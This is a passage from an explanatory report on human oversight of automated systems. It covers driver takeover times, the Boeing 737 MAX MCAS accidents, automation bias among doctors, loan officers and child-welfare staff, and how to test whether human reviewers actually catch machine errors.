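| Presses the pedal | 1 s | 1 s |
| Car brakes | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 8 s | 12 s |

The first driver stops 60 metres before the roadworks. The second would hit them at about 88 km/h if the car relied on her alone. Most of the difference comes from how long each driver takes to understand the situation, and a louder alarm would do little to shorten that time.

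Under the UN rule, the demand for the driver to take over before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed for ten seconds covers 361 metres. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for the minimum risk manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres and about nine seconds to stop. It must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the exit, unless it slows down sooner.

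For an unplanned event, the car can't issue the demand until it detects the problem. If a collision is so close that moderate braking can't prevent it, the regulation requires the car to brake hard or swerve by itself rather than depend on the driver's reflexes. The ten-second wait therefore applies to situations that the car can manage in the meantime.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers resume control. In this review, takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake. An earlier analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, but the averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

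Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton prompted 26 drivers to take back control in non-emergency conditions, while they were either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. Drivers responded more slowly and less consistently when they were reading. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The researchers urged designers to consider the whole range instead of the average.

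If the time a car allows for a takeover is based on the average, it will be too short for some drivers. Suppose all 100 drivers of one car take over in 4 seconds, while in another car 90 drivers take 3 seconds and 10 take 13. The average is 4 seconds in both cases, but if both cars allow 7 seconds, the 10 slow drivers of the second car will not take over in time. Real takeover times are more like the second case, as Liang and colleagues report that the distribution typically has a long tail of slow drivers.

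Under the UN rule, even a car travelling at 130 km/h could be at a standstill after about 19 seconds, so a driver who took 25.7 seconds would find it already stopped. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry, and an escalating warning would probably have shortened the longest times. But some drivers will still be asleep or ill, and no time budget is long enough for them. A designer can choose a time budget that suits, say, 99 drivers in 100, but still needs a fallback for the remaining driver.

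#### The first response is not yet control

Even a driver who responds quickly may need several more seconds to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, an experiment with 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react by pressing a button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, for a total of about 7 seconds. The time to regain control varied much more (0.05 to 21.20 seconds) than the reaction time (1.95 to 5.55 seconds), so a test that measured only the button press would have missed most of the variation.

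Seven seconds is also a common time budget in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, but some of those studies found it too short. Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the time a driver is predicted to need. From the budgets recommended in a handful of studies, they calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. These averages are a rough guide, because the studies used different traffic situations and measures of success.

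A much longer time budget is not necessarily better, because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Beyond a certain point, extra time also does little for safety. Liang and colleagues therefore favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. This requires predicting how long a particular driver will take at that moment, and if the prediction is too optimistic, the driver gets too little time.

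#### Takeovers on real roads

Most of these measurements come from simulators, where a request marks the start of the handover. On the road, drivers often take over without a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system had disengaged. A designer therefore has to specify which input prevails while both the driver and the system are acting on the car.

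Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They compared the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, in the five seconds before and after disengagement. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the minimum was lower afterwards. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system had disengaged. Danger can therefore continue to grow after a person has taken control, so safety functions such as automatic braking should remain available during those seconds. The takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, because the gap was already shrinking and the system might have done worse.

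Some takeover requests come too late for any driver to respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two production-style systems in real vehicles, in scenarios where the car left its lane. The request came on average 0.56 seconds before the departure in one vehicle and 0.47 seconds before it in the other, so a driver who waited for the request had about a fifth of the average takeover time. A log would still record that the car had asked the driver to take over, so investigators have good reason to check when the request came before they blame the driver.

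### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a fault in the 737 MAX, but two crews did not respond as it expected. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it.

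Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds. They could also use a separate pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor from these commands.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that when assessing the danger, Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act immediately to counter it and follow the procedures they had memorised. US aviation guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other warnings at the same time.

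On the accident flights, a faulty reading made the control column shake to warn of a stall and, at the same time, set off alerts that the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures to follow while the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down.

- **Lion Air, the flight before the first accident.** The crew countered several movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the motor back on, the problem returned, and he cut it out again. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser manually.
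- **Lion Air flight 610, 29 October 2018.** A different crew, on the same aircraft, countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
- **Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, 10 March 2019.** The captain began to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started. The crew then appears to have used the cutout switches, but the stabiliser stayed out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. Shortly before impact, the motor was apparently connected again and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

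The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers account for every alert that could accompany a failure, and that aircraft show pilots more clearly which action comes first.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to the failure in about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its own test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic", CBS News reported from a congressional investigation. The assumed response time was one reason Boeing put the failure in the less severe category of "major", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, and Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration about the simulator trial. The category determined how strict the safety requirements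 for the design were.

In TS 8200's terms, the pilots had working control points, but the system largely failed the first condition because it did not show its state clearly enough for them to control it. The choice of control point also mattered, since the switches on the wheel countered one movement at a time, while the cutout switches prevented further movements. Neither the trim system nor the cutout switches returned the aircraft to a balanced position on their own, so the Ethiopian crew still had to deal with the effects of MCAS after apparently disconnecting it.

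A bank's emergency plan could have the same weakness. If the bank tests the plan by telling an officer that the lending software has failed and timing how quickly she stops it, the result leaves out the time she would need to notice the failure herself among a dozen other alerts.

### When nobody can be fast enough

If harm can occur within two seconds and a person needs five to take over, the designer cannot rely on a handover. People can still exercise control by setting limits beforehand, having the system enter a safe state automatically, or delaying its actions until someone has had time to intervene.

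**Limits set beforehand** restrict what the system can do before anyone steps in. The UN regulation does this by confining automated lane keeping to certain roads and speeds. A bank could cap the refusals its software sends each hour. If the cap is 60 and staff need 65 minutes to notice a fault and stop the letters, no more than about 65 people receive a faulty refusal. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, setting such a limit can itself be a form of meaningful human control. But a limit covers only the harms someone foresaw. The cap on refusals, for example, would not prevent all 65 from going to applicants in the same neighbourhood.

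**Automatic safe states**, such as the minimum risk manoeuvre, need no human approval at the moment of danger. They work only if the system can reach a state that is safe enough, and a car that can't reach a hard shoulder may have to stop in its lane. Needless stops are dangerous too, so designers have to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

The mechanism should also work when the main system is out of control. A stop command is useless if the lending software cannot receive it. The bank could instead have its separate mail system hold every batch of letters that lacks a fresh approval code. The letters would then not be sent if the software, the network or the officer failed to respond.

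Regulators are extending this approach to vehicles that drive themselves entirely. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for them in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) received one of the resulting texts, draft Regulation No. 185, on 28 July and then issued a notice giving countries six months to object. Unless they do, the regulation will count as adopted. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. Much of the human control over such a vehicle would then lie with the engineers who make that case and the authorities who assess it.

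**Delayed execution** gives people more time to stop an action before it takes effect. In the earlier example of faulty refusals, the officer needed 65 minutes to stop a batch that went out after 60. If the bank posted the letters half an hour later, she would have 25 minutes to spare. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes it in time. However, applicants wait longer for an answer, and the delay achieves nothing if no one looks at the batch.

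A car can give its driver more time to take over by slowing down, which the UN regulation allows during a transition demand. At 30 metres per second, the driver in the earlier example had 7 seconds before she had to brake. If the car had already been travelling at half that speed, it would have needed only 22.5 metres to stop, and she would have had 18.5 seconds, which is more than the nine seconds needed by the driver who was reading.

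## Preparing the person who reviews the machine's output

A well-timed handover achieves little if the person who takes over can't tell whether the machine is wrong. A loan officer who reviews recommendations all day faces this problem with every file. She needs competence, time, information the machine lacks, and the authority to disagree without being penalized.

### What an overseer needs

The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but a bank can grant that authority in its written policy and undermine it in daily practice. If it ranks officers by the number of files they close, every override lowers an officer's rank because it takes time. Loyalty to the employer can also discourage overrides. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed human resources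 and banking professionals, who saw it as their role to represent their employer's perspective and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A bank that wants its officers to stop unfair refusals should therefore tell them so explicitly, give examples, and not count overrides against them.

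A competent officer can decide a case without the software and knows where the software tends to fail. Other skills depend on the job. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that overseeing an autonomous vehicle may take sustained vigilance, while overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. AESIA recommends assessing people after training and paying special attention to training when the model or its data is updated.

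If the officer sees only the figures the software used, she can only weigh them differently. To find a factual error, she needs more, such as the original payslips, the applicant's letter about his stay in hospital, or permission to phone him. She also needs to learn how past decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were concerned that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's.

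### Twelve hundred cases and four overseers

Suppose the bank's software handles 1,200 applications a day, and four officers each have six working hours to review them. That gives them 4 × 6 × 60 = 1,440 minutes, or 1.2 minutes per case. If an officer needs six minutes to check a case properly, by opening the documents and comparing them with the software's data, the four officers can check 240 cases a day, or one in five. Checking all 1,200 would take 20 officers.

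The bank would do better to check 240 cases properly and acknowledge that the software decides the other 960 alone. Those 960 would fail the GDPR's test for meaningful human involvement, so the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to cover them. It could still require a click on every file, but its log would record each one as reviewed by a human whether or not anyone had checked it properly.

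It also has to choose the 240. The table assumes that 60 of the 1,200 decisions are wrong, and its figures are invented.

| The 240 cases | Wrong decisions among them | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 12 | 48 errors never reach an officer |
| The cases with the lowest confidence | 36 | Officers never see the errors that the software is confident about |
| All proposed refusals | 20 | Nobody looks for wrong approvals |
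| The 200 with the lowest confidence and 40 random others | 33 | Slightly fewer errors than with confidence alone |

The mixed selection is usually the best of the four. Officers catch about three fewer errors a day with it, but the random files show them how often the software is wrong when it is confident. Over 20 working days, they would see 800 random files containing about 22 errors, which may be enough for them to notice that most of the errors concern self-employed applicants. A bank that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful approvals could have officers spend most of their time on refusals instead, as long as they still review some random files.

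The bank can also make each check faster. If showing the payslip next to the income figure that the software read from it cuts a check from six minutes to four, the same officers can check 360 cases. Having officers review for longer is less promising because attention fades. Langer and colleagues mention that requirements could specify maximum durations for oversight tasks.

### Automation bias and complacency

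Even with six minutes per file, the officer may accept a wrong recommendation out of automation bias. If she acts on wrong advice, such as by refusing a sound applicant because the screen shows "reject", she makes an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when she misses a problem because the software did not flag it, such as a forged payslip in a file marked "approve".

Researchers distinguish this bias from complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes complacency as a tendency to rely on automation and bias as a tendency to adopt its advice without independent verification. The review explains both by how people allocate their attention. An officer who checks a dashboard of automatic refusals less often after six quiet months has become complacent. A colleague who reads the recommendation first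 and then skims the file for reasons to agree shows automation bias. Shorter or more varied shifts might help the first officer, while the second needs a change in how and when she sees the advice.

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to ignore a system's advice after seeing that it can be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a disease or a fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Lending involves both kinds of task, since a loan officer checks facts about the applicant and predicts repayment.

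### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

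| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying them directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong unusually often. The table compares correct suggestions with incorrect ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

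AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment with a commercial tool by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. But on healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Although this was a pilot with only 14 cases of each kind, it suggests that the cases a tool does not flag are the greater danger. At the bank, those are the files the software approves without comment, which is another reason to check some at random.

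False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent "unremarkable" without the AI but only 23.3 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent "unremarkable" both times.

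#### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

A person can disagree with an AI often and still absorb its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on the sums or repaid more.

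The "generic" AI used gender and nationality in its grades and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion. Yet the generic AI still shifted choices against women and Italians. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

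A low rate of agreement with the AI therefore does not prove that an overseer is independent. Advice that changes only a few decisions in every hundred can consistently disadvantage one group. Article 14's only requirement against automation bias is that overseers be aware of it. The experiment also casts doubt on the value of that awareness, because the generic AI influenced participants even though they had been warned.

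#### Language models that advise doctors

Language models present their advice in fluent prose, and doctors have also made mistakes by following it. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians worked on six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. That group's average accuracy was 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the cases that contained them.

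Advice that is usually right can still bring a net gain. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Patients would benefit on average from such a system, but some would suffer from mistakes their doctor would not have made alone.

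*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice led pathology experts into more errors than it corrected. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, and in 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. That is about 7 per cent of all assessments, but the experts must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice, because the AI was not always wrong. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but when they happened, the experts' estimates were further off.

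### When overseers catch the machine's errors

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so findings from one workplace may not hold in another. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, in the United States, resisted wrong scores better than most participants in these experiments. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from public records. When the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

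A technical fault then gave some cases the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others they investigated, which suggests that the workers had picked the right ones.

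The workers still went along with more than half of the wrong scores. Some of the investigations that followed may have been justified, because workers also consider what the caller tells them. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and the researchers could not vary the working conditions to find out which ones mattered.

The most likely explanation is that the workers had information the tool lacked. They heard the call and could open the records themselves, so when the fault turned part of a family's history into a zero, they could still find the correct entry in the database. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment, by contrast, saw only the characteristics the AI had already graded.

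De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to the time workers had to inspect the records, their freedom to disagree and their earlier experience of deciding without a score. Staff who start after a tool is in use may lack that experience, and others may lose the skill over time. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have shown workers that the inputs were wrong, or discouraged them from opening the records.

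The type of error also matters. Anyone who opens the file can see that a zero is wrong, and a loan officer could catch a misread income the same way. She would find it much harder to notice that the model gives too much weight to a short employment history.

Doctors in a field trial also showed no sign of copying a language model wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This does not show that the doctors would have caught an error, and the notes would also have looked alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

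### Do the usual remedies work?

#### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation of why the software recommends a refusal often fails to protect the officer from wrong advice, although it is meant to let her judge whether the reason is sound. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made wrong advice more persuasive, including one where the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

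Cited sources may have a similar effect. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model contradicted a physician's correct answer 48 times. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They also adopted correct advice more often when they thought a citation supported it (76.9 per cent of cases) than when they did not (34 per cent). The citations may not have caused these differences, because physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more favourably.

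Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The officer can't check a line like "debt ratio: strong negative effect", but if she sees "Monthly income 1,900 euros" beside the payslip, she can spot a misread figure in seconds.

A confidence display is meant to show the officer when to check a file more carefully. It adds little reading time, but it can't reveal errors the software makes with high confidence, and people may ignore the warning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even though they knew the system was unreliable. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's probability for every statement did barely better than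 the AI alone. The bank will probably gain more by using confidence scores to choose which files its officers read.

#### Training

All the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had received training in AI, and the inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training was not enough but not how much it helped. Green similarly reports from older research that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Experience with the task gave more protection in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but a bank can't give its reviewers that experience in a two-day course.

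AESIA recommends training reviewers with deliberate errors. This may work better than a lecture about bias, but the recommendation is not yet backed by a trial. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The exercise also produces a detection rate, which the bank will need when it tests the whole arrangement before deployment.

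#### Making people judge first

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. The pathology experts also made initial estimates first. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, so neither can show how much deciding first helped. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion.

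The main drawback of judging first is that it takes longer, because an officer who has to form her own view can't use the recommendation as a shortcut. If comparing the two views adds a minute to the six-minute check, the four officers can handle about 205 files a day instead of 240. People who have already committed to an answer may also stick to it when it is wrong, as the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data often did. Judging first therefore suits decisions where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

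#### A second reader

Having a second officer read each case halves the number of cases the bank can check. Suppose 5 per cent of decisions are wrong and each officer independently detects 70 per cent of the errors in her files. If the four officers check 240 random cases once, they catch 8.4 of 12 errors on average. If they check 120 cases twice, they catch 91 per cent of 6 errors, or about 5.5. Because the bank catches fewer errors overall with second readers, it should reserve them for cases where missing an error would do serious harm.

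As with the AI Act's two-person check, the second reader adds less if both officers see the same wrong recommendation. When the suggestion was wrong, two of the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would both have misrated the image about 64 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes had been independent. The bank should therefore hide the recommendation from the second reader, which takes no extra staff time. Adding a second reader is also not always the best use of staff time. In the Swedish screening trial, AI-supported reading, usually with one radiologist, found more cancers than the standard two readers without AI.

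### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

None of these remedies makes people reliable at catching wrong outputs, and Green concludes that governments should stop depending on human oversight as a safeguard. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined on human oversight of government algorithms, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

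Reviewers have made both kinds of mistake. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, typically for the worse. They detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also sees a contradiction in the role. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than predicting for themselves.

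Green's second objection is that people approve flawed systems because they trust human oversight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Oversight also shifts blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

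Green would instead make agencies obtain public approval for each algorithm before using it and justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, makes the similar but narrower argument that organisations should use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people do better in well-designed roles. Green accepts that some improvement is likely but leaves open how much. The Allegheny County workers show that people can catch some errors in real, high-stakes work. Their example also weakens the claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That claim holds mainly when the overseer has no information beyond what the machine uses. A worker can notice that a score is based on an input wrongly set to zero without being a better forecaster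 than the algorithm.

Green's argument is strongest where an organisation uses oversight to excuse a defect it knows about. No reviewer could make a facial recognition system that is wrong 96 per cent of the time acceptable, and a bank that knows its model fails self-employed applicants should repair it or stop using it for them. The argument is weaker where a system is generally sound and the officer's job is to catch an occasional misread payslip. But Green's point about blame applies in both situations. If a bank gives four officers 1,200 files a day, the managers who set that workload are responsible for the errors that get through.

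## Testing whether oversight works before deployment

Before a bank relies on its officers to catch errors, it can test them on files in which it already knows which recommendations are wrong. The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not prescribe such a test. Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist that an auditor ticks off and an experiment that measures whether overseers detect and correct errors.

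### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns each requirement of Article 14 into an item that an auditor can confirm. Langer and colleagues give three examples: someone has made the overseer aware that she may trust the system too much, she has received adequate training, and there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has a similar item for manual override, for which the assessor confirms that a human operator can take control at any time.

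Checking this list takes little effort and finds missing prerequisites. An auditor can discover that a stop button is not connected without running an experiment. But a loan officer could satisfy all three items and still accept most of the wrong recommendations she sees. The auditor could keep adding items, such as her skills or the length of her shifts, and still not know how many errors she catches.

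An experiment can directly measure whether oversight works and compare designs, such as a screen that shows the payslip beside the income figure and one that doesn't. But it takes staff time and someone trained in experimental methods, which a small company may not have, and the result may not hold in another workplace or after an update.

Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. But a checklist can give clear results even when officers miss half the errors. The bank should therefore use the checklist to fix obvious defects, then run an experiment wherever a missed error could seriously harm someone.

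In its *Human review* guidance, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to document a test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance.

### A test in six steps

1. **Choose the outcome.** Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do so: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and deciding better together than either party would alone. A bank that wants officers to catch wrongful refusals should measure how many wrongful refusals remain after their review.
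2. **Sample realistic cases.** The files should match those that officers will actually receive, including the dull ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. A test that used only promising candidates would miss this.
3. **Insert known errors at a realistic rate.** If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, about one file in 20 should contain an error. The errors should resemble real failures and include both wrong refusals and wrong approvals.
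4. **Use the real overseers under normal time pressure.** If officers will have 1.2 minutes per file in practice, they should have 1.2 minutes in the test, with the usual screen and the usual interruptions.
5. **Compare the person alone, the machine alone and both together.** Officers can judge a random share of the files without seeing a recommendation, so that nobody has to judge the same file twice. The software's own score needs no extra staff time.
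6. **Fix the pass mark in advance.** Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation could justify any form of oversight as the best possible one.

Researchers disagree about step 5. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That comparison can make oversight look successful even when the physician adds nothing to the AI. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, a model predicted admissions with 86.7 per cent accuracy alone and 86.2 per cent when a formula added the nurses' predictions as votes. This did not test oversight, because the nurses did not review the model's output, but a hospital would need to know the model's accuracy alone to judge whether adding the nurses' predictions helped.

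### Two recent tests

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants looked at ten patients' data and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that each patient would need emergency care. They did this without AI, with an AI's percentage prediction, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

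Accurate AI predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent on the researchers' measure, even when the notes beside the prediction did not support it. The researchers therefore recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI output. A test that used only the AI's better predictions would have missed the drop in performance.

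Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also got a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had.

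When the suggested mark was too harsh and was presented as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Labelling the suggestion as AI-generated widened that gap by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Loan officers may behave differently, but a bank that tested them only on wrong approvals could miss a tendency to accept the software's wrong refusals.

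Every proposed mark in this experiment was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted all marks would have done as well as one who could tell a fair mark from an unfair one. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes correct outputs and measures how often people reject them.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse such judgements. When an overseer rejects an output, the rejection is a **hit** if the output was wrong and a **false alarm** if it was correct. Suppose a loan officer reviews 4,000 files, 200 of which contain inserted errors. She catches 120 of the errors and rejects 10 per cent of the correct outputs.

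| | She rejects | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong outputs | 120 hits | 80 misses |
| 3,800 correct outputs | 380 false alarms | 3,420 correct acceptances |

The theory assumes that each file arouses some degree of suspicion in her, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. **Sensitivity**, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The **response threshold**, $c$, is the degree of suspicion at which she starts to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI work, with $H$ for the hit rate and $FA$ for the false-alarm rate:

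$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

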